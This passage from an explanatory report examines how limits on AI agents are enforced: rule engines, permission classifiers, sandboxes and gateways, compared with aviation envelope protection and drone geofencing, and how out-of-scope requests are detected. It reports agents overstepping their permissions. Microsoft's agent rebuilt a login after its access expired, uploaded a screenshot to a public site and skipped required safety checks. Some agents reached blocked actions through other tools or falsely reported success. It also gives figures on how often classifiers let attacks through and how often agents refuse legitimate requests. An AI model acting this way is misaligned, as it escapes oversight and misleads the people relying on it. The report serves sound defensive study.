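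Yu and colleagues also used 16 banking tasks with planted attacks to compare their system with *Progent* (2025), a rule engine that blocks any call its rules don't permit. In the version they tested, a model writes a new policy for each task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed, without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 62.5% |
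| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

The difference between the two engines on ordinary tasks is not statistically significant. The comparison was also made by NOMOS's own developers. Progent's developers report a better result for their automatic version, in which 1.0% of attacks succeeded and task completion fell by three percentage points.

Most of the attacks that got past Progent came in tasks such as "pay the bill, like last month". The user had not named an account, so a policy written from the request could not specify the right one. NOMOS used a fixed rule allowing payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before. That rule stopped the attacker, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

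### Two commercial designs

Microsoft rebuilt its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, after four failures that involved no attacker. When the agent's access to a code repository expired, it read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It uploaded a screenshot to a free public website because it had no tool to read the image. It found a customer's credential and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. It also ran only three of the five required safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, because the logging service had failed and an earlier case looked similar.

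Microsoft now uses four layers of control:

- **Sandbox.** Code written by the model runs in a small virtual machine, separate from the harness. Microsoft blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them, so the screenshot could not leave.
- **Credentials.** Programs in the sandbox receive a placeholder instead of a password or key. A proxy outside swaps it for a real credential, which is valid for one call, one destination and one operation.
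- **Approval.** The agent can read freely, needs a person's approval for changes and cannot delete anything. Microsoft is building an independent check that would let low-risk changes through after weighing the operation, its target and the evidence for it.
- **The caller's role.** Someone with permission only to read cannot get the agent to make changes on their behalf.

The sandbox and the credential proxy would not have prevented the virtual machine's shutdown, because the agent had valid access and used it wrongly. Microsoft also found that the agent could sometimes carry out a blocked action through a different tool, and that an outside supplier could expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved them. Microsoft says it has closed both gaps. A legitimate query can still return a secret as ordinary text, and Microsoft is piloting a filter for that.

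Amazon's AgentCore relies more on the gateway. Brooker, an engineer who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, describes it in *Agent Safety is a Box*, a post on his personal blog. Each session runs in an isolated environment that can send traffic only to the gateway. The gateway applies rules written in a language called Cedar. Developers can also write the rules in English, and software translates them into Cedar.

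Brooker gives a rule that permits a refund only if the account is called "refund-agent" and the amount is below 500, and no prompt can change it. He also describes a stricter policy in prose, under which a refund cannot exceed the purchase price and each order can have only one. The rule doesn't enforce that policy because it checks only the account and the amount. It would let the agent refund 499 on an order worth 20, and then do so again. To enforce the policy, the gateway would also need the order's price and refund history. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes more generally that "determinism is not the same as correctness": a program can apply an incomplete rule the same way every time.

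### Approval by a second model

Someone has to judge any command that no rule covers, and people do this poorly when there are many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In auto mode, a second model, the *permission classifier*, makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August, and it is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

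According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier doesn't review file reads, file searches or commands covered by a user's own narrow permissions. It also skips edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them in the project's change history. It reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

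*Intent Contracts* (2026) points out that this protection also hides the agent's stated reason for its choice from the classifier, which then has to reconstruct it. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

The published tests give very different impressions of how well auto mode works.

| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
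|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of overreach, and 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues: all 253 state-changing actions on ambiguous requests | 81.0% | Not given |
| Ji and colleagues: the 160 actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic: 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not given |

The independent figures come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk is not. More than a third of the agent's actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviewed. The agent often made these edits when the command-line tool it expected was unavailable, so part of this gap may come from the test environment. Among the actions it did review, the classifier allowed most of the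 dangerous ones and blocked almost a third of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload. Anthropic's analysis supports this. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Requests with an unclear target make this judgement harder. The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on 52 cases, which are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. AmPermBench tested the April 2026 version of the classifier, and Anthropic has since given it more information about the project and added categories it should never approve.

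In the test with planted commands, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Still, the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, which is hard to explain by indifference alone. Auto mode is probably an improvement for people who approve everything, but Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

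Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a program with a harmful function hidden inside. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so the figures don't describe the product as sold. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks. When they replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, the rate fell to 6.9%.

Caper runs each command in a sandbox first and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If it rejects them, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier state. The model blocked 1.0% of harmless commands that looked identical to the dangerous ones when it had the record of effects, compared with 61.8% when it didn't. The median decision took 3.2 seconds with the record, about the same as without it.

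The shop could use this method for `clear_orders.py` by running the script on a copy of the database. It could not use the method for a refund, because restoring a sandbox does not bring back money that has left the account. A program may also behave differently in a later run, or detect that it is in a sandbox.

### Permitted steps and unwanted results

Suppose the shop's developers need the spring test orders to reproduce a bug, but the manager doesn't know this and asks the agent to delete them. The deletion would pass every check in the first table, because the account has permission, the orders carry the test mark and the manager asked for it. The rules cover only the operation itself, so they miss a mistake about its purpose.

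*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a gap between three levels. People authorise a task, software checks individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A log might show 47 approved steps without indicating what outcome they were leading to.

Some totals are easy to check. The refund agent has a daily cap of £1,000 because 30 refunds of £50 can do much more damage than one. Combinations of different actions are harder to check. The shop might let the maintenance agent read customer records and email a contractor, but object if it emails the contractor data from those records. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) handles such cases by recording which earlier events led to each action. Its monitor can block an email because the content derives partly from a secret and partly from an untrusted source, even if the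 tool and recipient are otherwise acceptable. But someone must have anticipated the combination and written a rule for it, and nobody at the shop would have written one about test orders and an unfixed bug.

*Intent Contracts* tries to make the check account for purpose. The planning model has no tools. It produces a goal, a scope and an exact quote from the user, and a small trusted model then decides what the user authorised and writes the tool call. This gives the trusted model more information than a bare command would, but the decision still depends on how a model interprets a sentence, which was the source of most of auto mode's errors.

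### How enforced limits weaken

Permissions loosen over time because every interruption gives users a reason to add an exception. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it runs, but a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

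A broad credential can also let an agent bypass a narrow rule. A £50 refund cap at the gateway doesn't apply to requests that take another route. Microsoft's experience with a second route to a blocked action suggests that the shop should set the same cap on the agent's payment account.

Tightening every rule makes the agent less useful. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which translates written instructions into Cedar rules, reports from field tests that when rules are too narrow, this loss is large enough that developers switch the protection off. If a shop's refund agent blocked every genuine bill or complaint with an unusual detail, staff would soon ask for an exception.

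A stricter defence does not always prevent more useful work, however. Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including auto mode, on many tool calls that the current task did not need, and weighted each call a defence allowed by the harm it could do. Two of the defences scored almost the same on this measure, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks under the slightly stricter one. A company can therefore do better than just choosing how strict to be, but it has to measure both what a defence allows and what work it prevents. Counting successful attacks can miss dangerous calls that a defence would have allowed, because the agent may never have proposed them.

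### Limits that only words can express

The shop still has reason to keep its written instructions, because enforcement outside the model can't cover every risk. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls asking a model to obey a policy "Pretty Please" enforcement, and objects that it depends entirely on a highly random system. The objection is fair for the £50 cap, which the payment system can enforce exactly. But the paper also acknowledges at least one life-threatening risk for which no deterministic mechanism exists.

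No program can check exactly whether a customer's goods really arrived damaged. The shop can enforce a rough substitute, such as requiring a photograph for claims above £20, but a customer can photograph someone else's broken cup. The refund agent has other limits that a program cannot check exactly. It should not promise a customer something the shop cannot deliver, and it should ask a colleague if a complaint seems odd, even when the amount is small.

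Written instructions also have a measurable effect. In tests for *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent that had not received the policy, and so could hardly follow it, made forbidden calls in over 98% of the episodes designed to provoke them. Adding the policy text to its prompt was enough to reduce the rate to about 15%. When a separately trained guard model checked the agent's calls, the rate was about 8%. Brooker, who argues for strict controls outside the agent, also says careful prompting helps agents succeed at their tasks and is insufficient only for safety.

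Permission classifiers also depend on written instructions. Anthropic's classifier uses an English prompt that describes what counts as destructive, what the user has authorised and which exceptions apply. If the shop used a permission classifier, it would have to write down what "routine maintenance" includes, and the wording would matter as much as it does in the agent's own instructions. The shop should therefore put every limit it can count or look up into the payment system, the database or the gateway, and set the amounts low enough that it can tolerate the agent's mistakes about the other limits.

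## What do flight envelope protection and drone geofencing show about hard limits?

Enforced limits are older than AI agents. The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 as the first airliner whose software kept pilots inside the full *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft stays controllable and intact. Accident investigators have since examined in detail how such limits can fail.

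### How envelope protection works

In older aircraft, cables or hydraulics carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces on the wings and tail. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* explains that nothing in such a system prevents a stall or an excessive bank. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which use rules called *control laws* to calculate how far to move each surface.

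Under Airbus's *normal law*, the computers limit angle of attack, load factor, pitch, speed and bank, according to the manufacturer's manual as cited by the pilots' website Code7700. The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the aircraft stalls and the wing loses much of its lift. The *load factor* is the force on the aircraft as a multiple of gravity, written as g. Too high a load factor can break the structure.

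Germany's accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015), describes how the angle-of-attack protection works when a pilot is flying by hand. Below a first threshold, AlphaProt, the pilot flies normally. Above it, the position of the stick selects an angle of attack. If the pilot lets go, the computers lower the nose until the angle returns to AlphaProt. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the angle stops rising at a second threshold, AlphaMax, which is below the angle at which the wing stalls.

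Both thresholds fall as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. On one flight at Mach 0.675, about two-thirds of the speed of sound, they were 4.2° and 5.8°.

Flight envelope protection can rescue a crew that has made a mistake. In July 2012, an Air France A321 lost speed on its approach to Paris without the pilots noticing. Its high angle of attack protection activated, and the aircraft was not damaged, according to BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014).

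Airbus (2023) reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. This is the manufacturer's own figure, and the protection may not account for the whole reduction because newer aircraft have other improvements too.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus uses hard limits. The computers limit the load factor to 2.5 g however far back the pilot pulls the stick. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, such as the 777, use soft limits. As the pilot nears a threshold, warnings sound and the controls become heavier, but the pilot can still exceed it with enough force.

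Aviation Today (1999) gives the argument for soft limits. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead may need more than 2.5 g to avoid it, and a Boeing pilot can pull 5 g. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who evaluated aircraft for a pilots' union, accepted that more than 3.8 g may damage an aircraft but pointed out that its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". Boeing's design philosophy makes the pilot the final authority (Flight Deck Friend, *Boeing versus Airbus*).

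A commentator in Marginal Revolution's *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* (2013) argues that hard limits let a pilot in an emergency pull as hard as possible without breaking the aircraft. The pilot immediately gets the most the computers allow and doesn't have to find the limit by feel. With a soft limit, a frightened pilot might pull too hard and damage the aircraft, or too gently and hit a mountain.

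The disagreement is therefore about whether a computer blocking a manoeuvre the pilot needs is more likely or more harmful than a pilot misjudging one. Airbus's accident figure doesn't settle this, because its examples of aircraft with envelope protection include Boeing's 777 and 787. An industry safety programme asked for protections in new designs "using hard or soft limits", according to SKYbrary's *SE040*, and left the choice to manufacturers.

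Airbus and Boeing aircraft can both lose flight envelope protections when systems fail. Airbus aircraft keep their normal-law protections after any single system failure, but some combinations of failures remove some or all of them. Boeing aircraft lose most protections when a failure puts them into a secondary mode, according to Airways.

### Limits that act on false measurements

The computers compare measured values with the limits, so a false measurement can make them act when nothing is wrong. Airliners have several sensors for important quantities to reduce this risk. Suppose each of three sensors gives a false reading on one flight in 10,000, and the failures are independent. The probability that at least two are wrong on the same flight is about

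$$3p^2 = 3 \times (10^{-4})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-8}$$

or three flights in 100 million. The numbers are only an illustration. The calculation no longer applies if the same weather blocks two sensors, and it doesn't cover mistakes in the software that compares them.

A software flaw of this kind injured passengers on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. Australia's accident investigators report in ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) that one of the three units that supplied flight data began to produce brief false values, probably because it labelled the value of one quantity as another. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false angles of attack by pitching the nose down.

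The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The other two units were working normally. The computers usually averaged the first and second angle-of-attack values and used the third as a check. If the first or second value deviated too far from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This method handled most false data, but not several spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

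Design reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all missed the flaw. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification limit for a hazard of this severity. Airbus then redesigned the method so that false data from any one unit could not affect it.

According to the BFU, Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014. During the climb, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5°, so their false readings matched. That angle was safe at the time, but AlphaProt, the angle above which the protection activates, fell as the aircraft flew faster. AlphaProt was 4.2° when the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. The computers therefore calculated that the angle was 0.3° too high and pitched the nose down.

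The co-pilot pulled the stick three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft kept descending, eventually reaching 4,000 feet a minute. The computers then rejected the third sensor because its readings differed from those of the two frozen ones. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off about 4,000 feet below where the descent began.

He had to keep pulling for almost an hour. Technicians on the ground, who had the sensor readings, eventually suggested switching off one of the units that processed the sensor data. This removed the angle-of-attack protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

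A month later, Airbus told crews in this situation to switch off two of the three units, and EASA made the procedure mandatory. An Airbus pilot cannot override the angle-of-attack limit with the stick but can remove it by shutting down the units that supply its data. US authorities later replaced the same procedure with a requirement that airlines inspect and replace certain sensors, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Airbus has also developed an autopilot that can compensate for sensor failures. It introduced this autopilot on the A350 and has been adding it to the A320 and A330 since 2020 (Airbus, 2023).

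A limit is therefore only as reliable as its measurement. The Lufthansa sensors also show that a stuck reading can be harmless at first and cause trouble a few minutes later because the limit has changed.

### Limits that people don't know they have lost

When flight computers detect unreliable data, they can withdraw the protection instead of acting on the data. This happened on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the flight.

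The A330 calculates its speed from air pressure in three tubes called Pitot probes. The computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one differs too much from the others, they average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject them and switch to *alternate law*, which has fewer protections. They do the same if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second.

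Ice crystals probably blocked the probes at 2:10:05. The autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to alternate law. Such blockages generally clear within a minute or two, but the pilot raised the nose and the aircraft climbed until it stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

A display showed "PROT LOST", and the other co-pilot read out that the aircraft was in alternate law. The BEA considers it possible that the pilot at the controls didn't fully understand what this meant. He may have shared the common belief that the aircraft could not stall, in which case a stall warning would have made no sense to him. "PROT LOST" was also imprecise, since the load-factor protection still worked. No message told the crew that the computers had rejected the speed measurements.

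The stall warning added to the confusion. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped.

The protection had also influenced the rest of the aircraft's design. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull the stick back further as a stall approaches. The A330 doesn't require this in alternate law, which the certification authorities had accepted because the aircraft normally had envelope protection. Without the protection, the pilots also lacked a cue that a conventional aircraft would have given them. They had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning.

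The second lesson is that people must know when a limit has been withdrawn and which limits remain. The computers on Air France 447 should not necessarily have kept every protection, because enforcing a limit with bad data can be dangerous, as Lufthansa 1829 shows.

### How drone geofencing worked

*Geofencing* uses software to keep a vehicle inside or outside an area on a map. The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, introduced no-fly zones in 2013. A DJI drone compares its GPS position with a map of restricted areas, warns the user when it is in or near one, and will not fly into one (Fortune, 2015).

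DJI began a public test of a more flexible system, Geospatial Environment Online (GEO), around the start of 2016. Schroth (2016) reported in *DJI releases public beta of GEO* that it blocked some flights but let users override the block in certain situations. The July 2016 version also included temporary restrictions around wildfires, according to DroneLife (2016).

DJI's warning zones needed no unlocking, while other zones required a DJI account or an application, according to Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS*. According to DJI's *What is the GEO-Information System?*, the company verified users by credit card or mobile phone number, and its verification partners could give those details to investigators. Because users knew that investigators could trace them, DJI did not have to judge every flight itself.

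### Why DJI replaced its no-fly zones

On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing its no-fly zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data. It had already made the change in Britain and several EU countries, including France and Germany, in January 2024 (DJI, 2025). It extended the change to Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June and planned to complete the EU rollout in January 2025. Pilots who install the update get an alert and then decide for themselves whether to fly on, even near airports, power plants or the White House (heise online, *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*).

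DJI gave several reasons in a second statement. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had never required geofencing, choosing instead measures such as *Remote ID*, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. DJI's map also didn't always match the FAA's. A pilot could get instant permission from the FAA's automated system and still have to wait for a DJI employee to unlock the drone. The problem was worst for emergency services, and Colorado's *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance* included a model letter for them to send to DJI.

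DJI added that GEO had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That description fits GEO's warnings but not the way it stopped drones from entering a zone.

Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* criticised the update's timing, because a DJI drone had just collided with a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The collision happened before the update, so the new policy can't have caused it, and the old system had not prevented that flight. Commercial UAV News objected that Remote ID has technical limits and that many owners of older drones probably don't comply with it. Remote ID also only helps the authorities find a drone and its operator, whereas a geofence can keep the drone out.

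The EU's rules also rely on warnings. Member states define the zones in which they restrict drones. Under a 2019 regulation, several classes of drone must have a *geo-awareness* function that alerts the pilot to a possible breach of these zones, but the regulation does not require the drone to stop. It must also alert the pilot if the drone's positioning is too poor for the function to work. The crew of Air France 447 needed this kind of warning about their speed data.

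DJI said the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but published no figures with this claim. Researchers could test the claim by comparing incidents in France and Germany with those in EU countries that kept the no-fly zones for another year. No such comparison appears to be public, so it is unclear whether warnings work as well as forced stops.

### What carries over to agents

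None of these aviation sources discusses AI agents, so the comparison is an inference from how the systems work. Envelope protection depends on a few measurable quantities, as do some of an agent's limits, but not the limits that depend on meaning. The shop's payment system can enforce the £1,000 daily cap more reliably than an aircraft can limit its angle of attack, because the payment system keeps its own record of payments and has no sensor that could freeze.

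Other limits depend on data that may be wrong. If an employee puts the test mark on real orders, the order database will allow the agent to delete them. Unlike a pilot, who cannot move a frozen sensor, an agent might also be able to change the data by adding the mark itself. The shop should therefore prevent the agent from changing either the marks or the limit.

Redundancy carries over from aircraft to AI agents only if the checks fail independently. If a company requires approval from three classifiers that all use the same model, they may misclassify a request in the same way, much as two sensors froze on the same flight.

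The risk of a limit also depends on what it does when it takes effect. A drone can hover at the edge of a zone, but an airliner has to keep flying, so its computers must move the control surfaces even when their data are wrong. A refund cap only blocks payments, so if it relies on a wrong total, a customer may have to wait, but the cap won't make the agent do anything. An automatic response that reverses changes or shuts down a server is riskier because it can cause damage itself when its data are wrong.

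The geofencing map carries over poorly to AI agents. The FAA decides where drones may fly in the United States and publishes the data, but no comparable authority does this for the systems an agent may use. The shop has to keep its own list, and if the list at the gateway differs from the permissions in the database, staff may encounter the same kind of mismatch as DJI's customers.

The lesson of Air France 447 largely applies to agents. If the gateway fails or a developer switches off a check, staff need to see which limits still hold. A general message like "protection reduced" would leave them to work out whether the refund cap is still active. They also need practice handling complaints without the cap, or they may miss a series of excessive refunds.

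The case for soft limits is weaker when a language model is choosing the actions. Rogers wanted a trained pilot who could see the mountain to be able to override the limit. A cap that the agent could override would be little better than a written scope instruction. But a manager may know something the rule doesn't account for, such as that a customer is owed £60. The shop can make the cap hard for the agent and soft for a named manager, and record who approved each exception, much as DJI tied unlocking to a phone number or credit card. It also needs to handle exceptions quickly, since delays in unlocking were one reason DJI gave for abandoning its no-fly zones.

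## How can an exit from the domain be detected?

An *exit* is the moment when a condition of the agent's domain stops holding while the agent is acting. Software cannot always detect an exit by measurement alone, because parts of the domain depend on meaning.

The shop's refund agent could leave its domain when it receives an *out-of-scope request*, a request for something the deployment is not meant to do. For example, a customer whose thermometer arrived broken might ask whether her child's fever is dangerous.

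The environment may also become unfamiliar even when the request is legitimate. Suppose the courier starts marking parcels as "delivered" when they reach the local depot. The agent would then turn down customers whose parcels are missing, because their records look normal.

The deployment itself may also have changed since the shop approved it. For example, an update to the order tool may let the agent cancel orders. A filter on customers' messages could catch the question about the fever, but not the courier's new practice or the updated tool.

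### Out-of-scope requests

A correct answer can still be out of scope. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a model in a clinical research platform that should only explain how to configure the system. If a user asks it for treatment advice, even accurate advice may breach regulations or professional norms. A check for false or offensive output would miss such an answer.

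Older chatbots sorted each message into one of a fixed list of *intents*, such as "check my balance". A classifier that must choose from the list will assign the question about the fever to the closest intent. Developers can add an out-of-scope class, or reject a message when even the most likely intent has a low probability. In 2019, Larson and colleagues published CLINC150, a data set for this problem with 22,500 queries covering 150 intents and 1,200 that fit none of them. The classifiers they tested sorted the in-scope queries well but were poor at recognising the rest. An out-of-scope class is hard to learn because it contains everything else that anyone might ask.

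Current filters often rely on the language model itself. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a gate that receives a request and a scope, then passes the request to the agent, rejects it, or reroutes it. The gate uses signals from the model's internal state, as the probe of Yunis and colleagues did.

Tests of such filters treat requests far from the permitted domain separately from requests near it. For the refund agent, a question about virology is far away, and a refund request from someone who has simply changed her mind is near. The near request is probably more common, and it can cost the shop money.

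*OffTopicEval* measured missed exits and false alarms. It turned each model into 21 agents, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, using system prompts that listed permitted and forbidden behaviour. The out-of-scope requests were exam questions on unrelated subjects. In a harder version, another model disguised each question as something the agent should handle. The table shows the English results for six models.

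| Model | Legitimate requests refused | Out-of-scope requests accepted | Disguised out-of-scope requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

The paper's conclusion that all models remain "highly operationally unsafe" fits the open-weight models, such as Qwen and Llama, much better than it fits Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.1. The latter two were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better. But nearly all the out-of-scope requests were far from the agents' work, so even the best scores are weak evidence of how an agent would handle the customer who has changed her mind.

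The paper's averages of 12.24% of requests missed, and 70.72% when the requests are disguised, need correcting. The 12.24% matches the average for only three models, Llama-3.3 (70B), Qwen-3 (235B) and Gemma-3 (27B). The average for the 12 open-weight models in the main comparison is about 30%. The 70.72 appears to be the increase in percentage points for the same three models, which accepted about 83% of the disguised requests.

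A single miss can also make later ones more likely. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of the undisguised out-of-scope questions, but only 53.0% after it had accepted one disguised question. A filter that judges each message on its own would avoid this effect, but might misclassify a customer's reply such as "yes, the blue one".

Stricter prompts can reduce missed exits but cause more false alarms. With a reminder to focus on the system prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 6.2% of disguised requests, down from 62.7%, but refused 43.4% of legitimate ones, up from 3.3%.

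Ordinary quality scores may not reveal that an agent has left its domain without recognising it. In a very small test, *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) asked an agent ten out-of-scope questions, including whether it could design a metal-organic framework. The agent seldom recognised that the type of molecule was outside its scope, yet a second model consistently rated its answers as clear and relevant.

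### Tasks the agent cannot complete

A request can match the agent's purpose and still be impossible to fulfill because a tool is unavailable. If the payment service is down, the refund agent can read the complaint and the order but can't issue the refund.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) points out that an agent may get around a missing tool by using others or changing its approach, as Yu and Desell's coding agents did when they lost their editing tools. The paper's method therefore identifies the capabilities a task requires and removes those, so that any report of success must be false.

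An agent may instead invent a tool or misuse an irrelevant one. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that many agents did so even in simple cases, and argues that training models to reason better makes the problem worse. *OffTopicEval* partly supports this claim. On average, Qwen-3 models refused 74% of undisguised out-of-scope questions without step-by-step reasoning and 50% with it, but the 30-billion-parameter version improved from 82% to nearly 100% with reasoning.

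Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other, or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing tool or a contradictory record. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always declines. If an agent ignored the details and acted at random with probability $q$, its expected score would be

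$$q(1-q) \le \frac{1}{4}$$

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. These figures combine missed exits with excessive caution, so they don't show how often an agent acted when it should have stopped. They also include cases that are not strictly exits, such as a request with a missing detail. Still, the ability to decline was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so a company can't infer one from the other.

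Some agents noticed the problem too late. Asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first, found that no suitable seat was available and reported that the rebooking had failed. An evaluation of the final message alone might count this as a successful detection, so Liu and colleagues also check whether the agent called a tool that changes something.

In 166 of the pairs, the reason to decline was visible in the request or the list of tools. In the other 97, the agent could discover it only by using its tools. A filter that reads requests before the agent starts would miss all 97, however accurate it was.

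### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the refund agent receives 10,000 requests and 1% are out of scope. A detector with 95% sensitivity catches 95 of these 100 requests. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 legitimate requests, it adds 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 flags (16%) are then correct.

For a share $\pi$ of out-of-scope requests, sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of flags that are right is

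$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

Higher sensitivity would barely help here. Even if the detector caught all 100 out-of-scope requests, only 17% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct at the original sensitivity, the shop would have to cut the false-alarm rate to just under 1%.

A single accuracy score can mislead. *OffTopicEval* combines refusals and acceptances into one score, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 got 97.5. But if a shop received 10,000 requests, of which 1% were out of scope and none were disguised, Gemini would flag about 620 as out of scope at its error rates, and 16% of those flags would be right. Claude would flag about 114, and 83% would be right. Gemini would miss almost no out-of-scope requests, while Claude would miss about five.

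The second calculation is uncertain, however, because Claude's false-alarm rate is based on two wrong refusals among 1,050 legitimate questions. The true rate could plausibly be more than three times as high. The questions were also written by a model and checked by three people to confirm they were in scope, so they were probably clearer than the ones customers send.

The shop could pass flagged requests to a second detector. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 115 flags would remain, and 78% of them would be correct. Together, the detectors would miss about ten out-of-scope requests instead of five. The gain would be smaller if both detectors used the same model.

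The share of flags that are right also depends on who uses the agent. If 10% of requests were out of scope, as might happen in a public chat window, 68% of the original detector's flags would be right. The shop should therefore have staff label a random sample of its requests before it chooses a threshold. Otherwise staff may get so many false alarms that they stop reading them, like the users who approved nearly every permission prompt.

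### Unfamiliar environments

An environment monitor can measure how far current conditions are from those the shop has seen before. Suppose the courier's records normally say "delivered" in 30% of complaints about missing parcels, with a standard deviation of three percentage points from day to day. If the share rises to 45%, it is five standard deviations above normal:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{45-30}{3} = 5$$

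This would be a strong sign that something had changed, though it wouldn't identify the depot scans as the cause. For several measurements at once, engineers often use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which also accounts for how the measurements vary together:

$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of current values, $\mu$ is the list of usual values, and $\Sigma$ is a table of their variances and covariances. A pair of readings can then trigger an alarm even if each is normal by itself.

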